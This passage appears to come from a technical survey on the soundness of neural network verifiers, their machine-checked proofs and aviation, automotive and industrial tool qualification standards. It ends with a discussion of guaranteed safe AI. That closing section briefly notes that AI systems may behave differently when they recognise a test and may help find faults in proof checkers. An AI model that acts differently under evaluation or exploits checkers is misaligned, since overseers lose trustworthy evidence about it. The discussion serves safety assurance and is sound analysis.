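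*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language in which these rules take a few dozen lines, compared with thousands in existing libraries. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gave the language an exact meaning and added ProveSound, a program that checks each rule automatically.

The verifier's developer first states what the verifier records about each neuron and what those records mean. For instance, it may record a lower bound l and an upper bound u, meaning that l ≤ n ≤ u for a neuron with value n. The developer then writes a rule for each operation. ProveSound uses Z3 to check whether any numbers make the rule turn correct bounds into wrong ones. If none do, the rule is sound.

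The subtraction rule from the first section is a simple example, although the team did not test it. Suppose a ≤ p ≤ b, c ≤ q ≤ d and n = p − q. The correct rule sets l = a − d and u = b − c. Z3 searches for values with n < l or n > u and finds none, so the rule passes. n cannot be less than l because p is at least a and q is at most d, so p − q is at least a − d. The upper bound follows in the same way.

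The faulty rule sets l = a − c and u = b − d. Z3 can find the counterexample a = c = 0, b = d = 1, p = 1 and q = 0. All the incoming bounds are correct, but n is 1, which is above the upper bound u = 0, so the rule fails. The function g from the first section produces these values at x = 1. ProveSound can find them without being given g because it lets p and q vary separately.

A query includes only the neurons that one rule uses. If every rule turns correct bounds into correct bounds, so does any sequence of rules, so the result holds for networks with any number of layers. Width is limited, because a rule for a whole layer uses every neuron that feeds into that layer. Singh and colleagues set this limit at 2,048 neurons for their main timings and tested limits of up to 8,192.

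Many rules are harder to check because they bound a neuron with straight lines. For a ReLU whose input p ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the verifier DeepPoly uses the upper line

u(p − l) / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1 this is (p + 1)/2, the line in the previous section's example. To verify the rule for all l and u, Z3 has to reason about products and quotients of unknowns. That can be slow, but in principle there is a procedure that always finds the answer. Such a procedure may not exist for Sigmoid and Tanh, so Singh and colleagues left them out of their tests.

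They checked rules from seven published methods: interval bound propagation, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope. They also designed and checked four new variants. For the published methods, checking each rule for a simple operation such as addition or ReLU took less than 3 seconds, except for one multiplication rule that took 17 seconds. Rules for a fully connected layer took between 25 seconds and 15 minutes. Rules for max pooling, which outputs the largest of up to ten neurons, took between 4 seconds and about 6 minutes.

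The team tested ProveSound by inserting random bugs into the rules. ProveSound found most of them within seconds, though some in the pooling rules took up to half an hour. Because the bugs were artificial, the results don't measure how often published rules are wrong.

ProveSound would probably have missed the average-pooling fault that SoundnessBench exposed. A rule for average pooling takes a list of neurons and bounds their mean. auto_LiRPA put the wrong neurons in the lists, and ProveSound assumes the lists are correct. ProveSound also does not check the code that splits cases in branch and bound. It does not check rounding in the finished verifier either, because its Z3 proofs use real numbers.

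Some rules contain a loop, such as DeepPoly's repeated substitution of one layer's bounds into the next. Whoever writes such a rule must supply an invariant, a condition that remains true after every pass. ProveSound checks the invariant before using it, so a poor choice can cause it to reject a sound rule but not to accept an unsound one.

### From a network to the system it controls

An engineer usually wants a guarantee about the whole car, not just its neural network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) divides verification between a neural network verifier and a proof assistant, using Vehicle, one of the property languages that Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed.

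Write N for the network, S for the ordinary software around it, W for the physical world and Φ for the safety requirement. The engineer looks for a property ψ of the network such that

ψ(N) holds, and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

Marabou proves the first part. The second part says nothing about the network's weights, so a person can prove it in a proof assistant.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor misreads the car's distance from the centre line by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀, and outputs a change c in the sideways velocity. The property ψ requires that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

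|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let p₀ and p₁ be the car's last two positions. If neither the wind nor the velocity changed, the car would repeat its last sideways move, so its next position is

p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + (change in wind).

By ψ, c is within 1.25 of s₀ − 2s₁. Each reading is within 0.25 of the true position, so the positions cancel and only the errors remain:

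|p₂| < 1.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.

The next reading therefore lies within 3.25 of the centre, and ψ applies again at the next step. A car that starts at the centre never strays more than 3 units from it, however long it drives. Tools that bound a system's possible paths, like those in ARCH-COMP, rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. In each one, Vehicle declares the network as a function and specifies only ψ and the sizes of its input and output. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ is an axiom. In Isabelle it is an explicit assumption, so every theorem about the car has the form "if the controller satisfies ψ". The Agda and Rocq versions can also use Vehicle to check whether its stored verdict belongs to the current network file, but the Isabelle and Imandra versions cannot yet do this.

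If Marabou's verdict is false, the theorem still holds for every controller that satisfies ψ, but the installed network is not one of them, and the proof assistant cannot detect the error. This is a real risk, since Marabou produced false proofs on SoundnessBench. The user also has to trust Vehicle's compiler, which translates ψ once for Marabou and once for the proof assistant. If the two translations differ, each tool's proof may be correct, but together they do not prove the theorem for the whole system. Vehicle's team gives a written proof that the translation for proof assistants preserves meaning, but it assumes that several parts of the compiler work correctly.

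The second example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network computes each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Here ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose stays within a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that if the network satisfies ψ and the device waits between doses for at least as long as a dose takes to peak, the concentration never exceeds the limit.

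Daggitt and colleagues trained a small network that satisfies ψ, but they used simulated data and a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of blood. A network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy the safety property, so the proof rules out an overdose but not a failure to treat the patient.

### Networks defined inside a proof assistant

Vehicle keeps the network outside the proof assistant because putting realistic networks inside one appears impractical, according to Daggitt and colleagues. They report that earlier attempts to define trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra had trouble with size and supported only three kinds of operation, whereas PyTorch has about 3,500.

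George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) are nevertheless trying it in Lean with *TorchLean*. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of basic operations and lets the user choose the type of number used in the computation. The same definition of f could return an exact real number, a rounded single-precision number or an interval. TorchLean also includes CROWN-style bound propagation and can check certificates from outside verifiers against the graph.

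This design targets the mismatches that Cordeiro and colleagues call the implementation gap. The size of every array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible sizes. The network and its bounds also share one definition of each layer, which makes it harder for a verifier to use the wrong stride, as auto_LiRPA did.

Only part of TorchLean has been proved correct. George and colleagues have proved that, for supported operations, the method it uses to calculate gradients in training gives the correct derivatives. When TorchLean uses a graphics card, it calls outside code that has not been verified in Lean, and the team lists that code as something to trust. A network trained in PyTorch also has to be imported correctly. Like all Lean proofs, TorchLean's depend on Lean's kernel, in which people found several soundness bugs in 2026.

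### Verified programs compared with certificates

A verified program has no certificate to write or check, so it can return results quickly once it is set up. The Dafny certifier needs 8 milliseconds per output, while checking one of Marabou's certificates can take minutes even after minimisation. The comparison favours the Dafny certifier, which relies on networks trained for its method, whereas Marabou can be tried on any ReLU network of modest size.

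Verification need not make a program slow, as Kohlen and colleagues' program showed. The Dafny certifier took 19 hours on CIFAR-10 largely because it computes with exact fractions. Murray runs the same Gram iteration in double precision with a bound on the rounding error. This is orders of magnitude faster and still never underestimates the norm.

Certificates make a verifier easier to change than machine-checked proofs of its code do. Developers can completely rewrite the verifier's search, and the old checker will still work as long as the certificate format stays the same. Changing a verified program's code may require new proofs. Tobler and colleagues expect adding biases to be straightforward, but they would first have to extend the definition of a network that their proofs use. ConstraintFlow is more flexible, since an author can change a rule and check it again within minutes. However,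 it cannot confirm that the production code follows the rule, while a certificate does this for each verdict it covers.

A verifier can be proved sound and still be useless, since a program that never certified anything would also satisfy the Dafny theorem. A verifier that produces certificates can reach a correct verdict but fail to produce a valid certificate for it, as happened with some of Marabou's results on ACAS Xu.

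The two remedies can also work together. The certificate checker written in Imandra is a partly verified program, and much easier to verify than Marabou would be. Daggitt and colleagues expect that proof assistants will eventually check Marabou's certificates, so that ψ is no longer an unchecked assumption in the proof. Isabelle could then apply the theorem about the car to the actual network. But the network would have to be defined in Isabelle, which brings back the size problem that Vehicle was designed to avoid.

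## What safety standards ask of a verification tool

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that its software is safe. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, in which an independent body decides whether a system complies with the regulations. A manufacturer that wants to use a verifier's proof in this process must give the regulator evidence that justifies accepting it. Assembling this evidence is called tool qualification.

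### When an aircraft project has to qualify a tool

The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. It sorts software into levels A to E by how badly a failure would affect the aircraft, and lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level. Level A has the most objectives and level E has none.

*Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, 2017) explains that a project has to qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a DO-178C process and nobody verifies its output. An engineer who uses a neural network verifier only to look for bugs doesn't need to qualify it. If the engineer skips a required test because the verifier returned UNSAT, the project has to qualify the verifier or confirm the result another way.

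DO-178C then asks what harm an error in the tool could do.

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as code generators. An error in the tool could put an error into the aircraft.
- Criterion 2 covers verification tools that could miss an error and whose results also justify dropping some other verification or development step.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error but whose results do not justify dropping anything beyond the task they automate.

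The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why DO-178C treats criterion 2 tools more strictly at levels A and B. The standard relies on several layers of checking, each of which may catch errors another missed, and a criterion 2 tool removes a layer.

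A companion document, DO-330, sets out what each TQL requires. TQL-5 has 14 objectives, all about how the project uses and manages the tool. TQL-4 has 38, and 20 of the additional 24 concern how the developer planned, built and tested the tool. A project can therefore qualify a tool at TQL-5 without knowing how it was developed. Many verifiers come from universities, which may not have kept the records that TQL-4 requires.

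### What DO-333 adds for proofs

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a manufacturer get credit for a proof without first having to defend formal methods as an alternative to the usual methods, according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017). The slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* give the example of a flight guidance system. A model checker proves requirements such as "exactly one mode is active", and the proofs count towards the objectives that the detailed requirements are consistent and comply with the higher-level ones.

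In return, the manufacturer has to write the model and the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the analysis method is sound. According to the description of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, most practising engineers do not understand soundness well.

The DO-333 requirement applies to the verification method, and DO-330 covers the program that implements it. The Lipschitz certifier that Tobler and colleagues examined had faults in both its method and its implementation.

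### A neural network verifier that replaces tests

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its software is level B. A verifier proves that for every input in some set, the steering command stays within a safe range. The team wants to use this proof instead of robustness testing, which is DO-178C's term for running the compiled program on abnormal inputs.

The team has to qualify the verifier because the proof replaces a required process and nobody rechecks the UNSAT verdict. Criterion 1 doesn't apply because the verifier's output never becomes part of the aircraft's software. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the other two criteria with a tool that shows a program never divides by zero. Criterion 3 applies if a team uses this result only to support the accuracy of the source code, but criterion 2 applies if the team also drops the related robustness tests of the compiled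 program. The steering proof replaces such tests, so criterion 2 applies and the verifier needs TQL-4. For level C software, TQL-5 would be enough.

Pothon describes two options for a team if the verifier's developers cannot supply the records for TQL-4. The team can add the missing records itself, or it can qualify the verifier at TQL-5 and claim credit only for what the verifier checks directly. With the second option, the team would still have to run the robustness tests.

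Qualifying a verifier at TQL-4 would not be enough to replace robustness tests, because those tests examine the compiled program, while most neural network verifiers analyse the real-arithmetic network. The team would need a verifier that models the deployed arithmetic, or an error bound like Murray's.

### The effort of qualifying a formal tool

Engineers have qualified formal tools for real aircraft. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, gives the example of Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver that Airbus wanted to use to check C code for the A350. The qualification package contained a 65-page description of the solver's modules and about 600 tests, and the developers disabled every feature the package did not cover. The work took two to three person-months and must be repeated for each new version. Alt-Ergo has only about 10,000 lines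 of code, and Tinelli considers this approach infeasible for the major SMT solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines.

Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa studied tool qualification for NASA, using Kind 2, an open-source model checker that relies on SMT solvers. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* calls the work a simulated qualification, so the study shows how to prepare the evidence but not whether a regulator would accept that evidence on a real project.

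The first case study produced a TQL-5 package for Kind 2. The process that Wagner and colleagues describe has four steps.

1. List the DO-178C objectives that the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate.
2. Specify which of the tool's functions the project relies on.
3. Write requirements that define those functions precisely.
4. Develop tests that show the tool meets the requirements.

At TQL-5, most of the effort goes into the third and fourth steps. The project can leave out functions it doesn't need. If its models contain no arrays or records, for example, the package need not cover them.

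The quality of the evidence depends on those requirements and tests. For example, a qualification would probably have caught the average-pooling fault in auto_LiRPA if a requirement had covered overlapping windows and a test had used such a network with a planted counterexample. If the requirement had been only "supports average pooling", every test might have used non-overlapping windows, and the faulty tool would have passed.

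In the second case study, the team qualified a small certificate checker instead of Kind 2 itself. When Kind 2 proves a property P, it can write out a number k and a condition φ such that

- φ holds for the first k steps of every run,
- whenever φ holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step, and
- φ implies P.

Together these facts show that P always holds. An SMT solver writes a proof of them, and the proof checker, which has about 3,500 lines of code, confirms it. Wagner and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to qualify the proof checker instead of the model checker, Kind 2, because the second condition for qualifying Kind 2 no longer holds once the proof checker verifies its output.

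The approach takes extra computing time. In preliminary results, Tinelli reports that an SMT solver confirmed the certificates for ten small models in seconds. For three harder ones, it took between 2.5 and 3.3 times as long as Kind 2 had taken to prove the property. The checker also works only from Kind 2's translation of the model, not from the original. To address this, the team translated each model a second time with JKind, a similar tool from Rockwell Collins, and proved that the two translations behave alike. This catches a translation error unless both tools make the same one.

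### Who is responsible, and for which version

Some suppliers, including those of the static analysers Polyspace and Astrée, offer qualification kits with requirements, tests and template documents. But MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* states that the kit does not "prequalify" a tool. The user is still responsible for qualifying the tool again for each project.

This rule is awkward for research tools that change often. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) notes that the software verifier ESBMC may need to be qualified again after each release that changes what it can do. The version matters because ESBMC's wrong verdicts on neural network code disappeared in one release and came back in the next.

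DO-330 also mentions running two dissimilar tools as an alternative to qualifying one. Pothon recounts that an aviation working group could not agree on how to do this and withdrew its proposed paper. For neural networks, it would be hard to show that two tools are dissimilar. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate programs from different teams, yet both gave false proofs because of the same library.

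### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to assess whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or leave one undetected. If it could, they must then assess how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the fault.

| Chance of preventing or catching the tool's mistake | Tool confidence level |
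|---|---|
| High | TCL1 |
| Medium | TCL2 |
| Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL3, for the most critical functions, the standard favours validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard.

A verifier whose proofs replace testing would normally be classified TCL3, since little else would reveal a false proof. If a trustworthy checker confirmed every certificate, the manufacturer could argue for TCL1. The manufacturer would then need evidence that the checker, rather than the verifier, can be trusted, much as in aviation.

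IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts tools by what they produce. Class T1 tools, such as text editors without code generation, cannot affect the executable program. T2 tools test or verify the program and may miss a defect, while T3 tools, such as compilers, can introduce one. A neural network verifier is a T2 tool. For T2 tools, the standard requires documentation and an assessment of how far the project relies on them and how they could fail. For T3 tools, it also requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification.

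A verifier is classed as T2 whether its proof supplements the tests or replaces them, although a false proof does far more damage when it replaces them. The required assessment should identify this difference, but the standard leaves much to the assessor's judgment. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a white paper from a tool vendor, says that many standards derived from IEC 61508 do not specify how to qualify a tool for the most critical applications.

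The levels in different standards do not measure the same thing. For example, Rapita Systems, a tool vendor, uses evidence it produced for TQL-5, the lowest level in aviation, to support TCL3, the highest level for cars.

### ForMuLA and the draft standard for machine learning

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement. Nobody can do that for the weights of a trained network, so aviation authorities are developing separate rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA and its US counterpart, the FAA, want evidence that a network is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

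EASA and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, examined whether formal methods could supply such evidence. Their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), focuses on robustness. In slides, Cofer (2023) says the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key objectives and tried them on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. EASA and Collins concluded that the tools are not ready for general use. The tools need to handle larger networks and more kinds of network, especially those with many inputs.

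These limits remain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of methods for verifying aircraft collision avoidance, which found no tool that was both complete and scalable. Proofs of robustness around individual inputs also cover only small parts of the operational design domain, so even a thousand of them may leave most of it unexamined.

EASA's current guidance is a concept paper. Issue 02 of the paper covers what EASA calls Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning applications. EASA has since published the final report of a research project on approving machine learning, which it says will support its rulemaking.

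The industry standard is still unfinished. A joint committee of two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, has been writing it since 2019 under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE at one point gave 31 December 2025 as the publication target. The draft went out for open consultation in August 2025, and that month Jahn (2025) told an FAA meeting that the committee was aiming for June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of June 2027 for the standard's supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning.

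Until the standard is published, a manufacturer can apply DO-330 to a neural network verifier, but has no settled list of objectives that the verifier's proofs could satisfy.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger role for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a framework with three core components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

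The best argument for this plan is that testing gets weaker as systems become more capable. Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a system may face, and the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof covers every case in the model. An untrusted AI system can also write the proof, because a small checker can reject incorrect proofs.

Critics answer that the world model and the specification are weaker parts than the verifier. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model, but not that the model matches the world. The requirement that an aircraft stay on the taxiway can be written as |cte| ≤ d, but there is no agreed formula for "this system never helps anyone cause serious harm". In their survey, Mitra and colleagues report both problems in much simpler systems. Networks that interpret camera images usually lack formal specifications, and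 cameras and their surroundings are hard to model. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both the survey and the guaranteed safe AI paper, so the proposal's supporters know about these difficulties.

One reply is that a useful model can leave out most of the world. Mitra and colleagues describe perception contracts, which limit how far a network's estimate may be from the truth. For a lane-keeping car, a contract might require the estimated distance from the lane's centre to always be within r of the real distance. Engineers can then prove that the car stays in its lane whenever the contract holds, without modelling the pixels.

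The 2025 survey reports progress with this method. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the contract both fits the data and guarantees safety. For automated landing, this identified safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle. But a neural network verifier can't prove the contract itself, because the contract refers to the car's or aircraft's true position, which is not an input to the network. Engineers have to compare the contract with recorded or simulated data, so the overall guarantee still depends partly on testing.

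The verifier is less dependable than either side's best argument assumes. Mitra and colleagues write that networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art networks. The false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 also show that a capable AI system can help someone find faults in a checker. Developers can repair a checker once they see a false proof, as Lean's developers did. An omission from a world model is harder to find, because every proof about the model may be correct even if the model is incomplete.

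Proofs can also be used more modestly, without verifying the large network. In work on the taxiing aircraft, researchers left the network out of the analysis and calculated which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe. A small monitor can check for departures from those sequences during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position either, so the researchers had to express its rules entirely in terms of the network's estimates.
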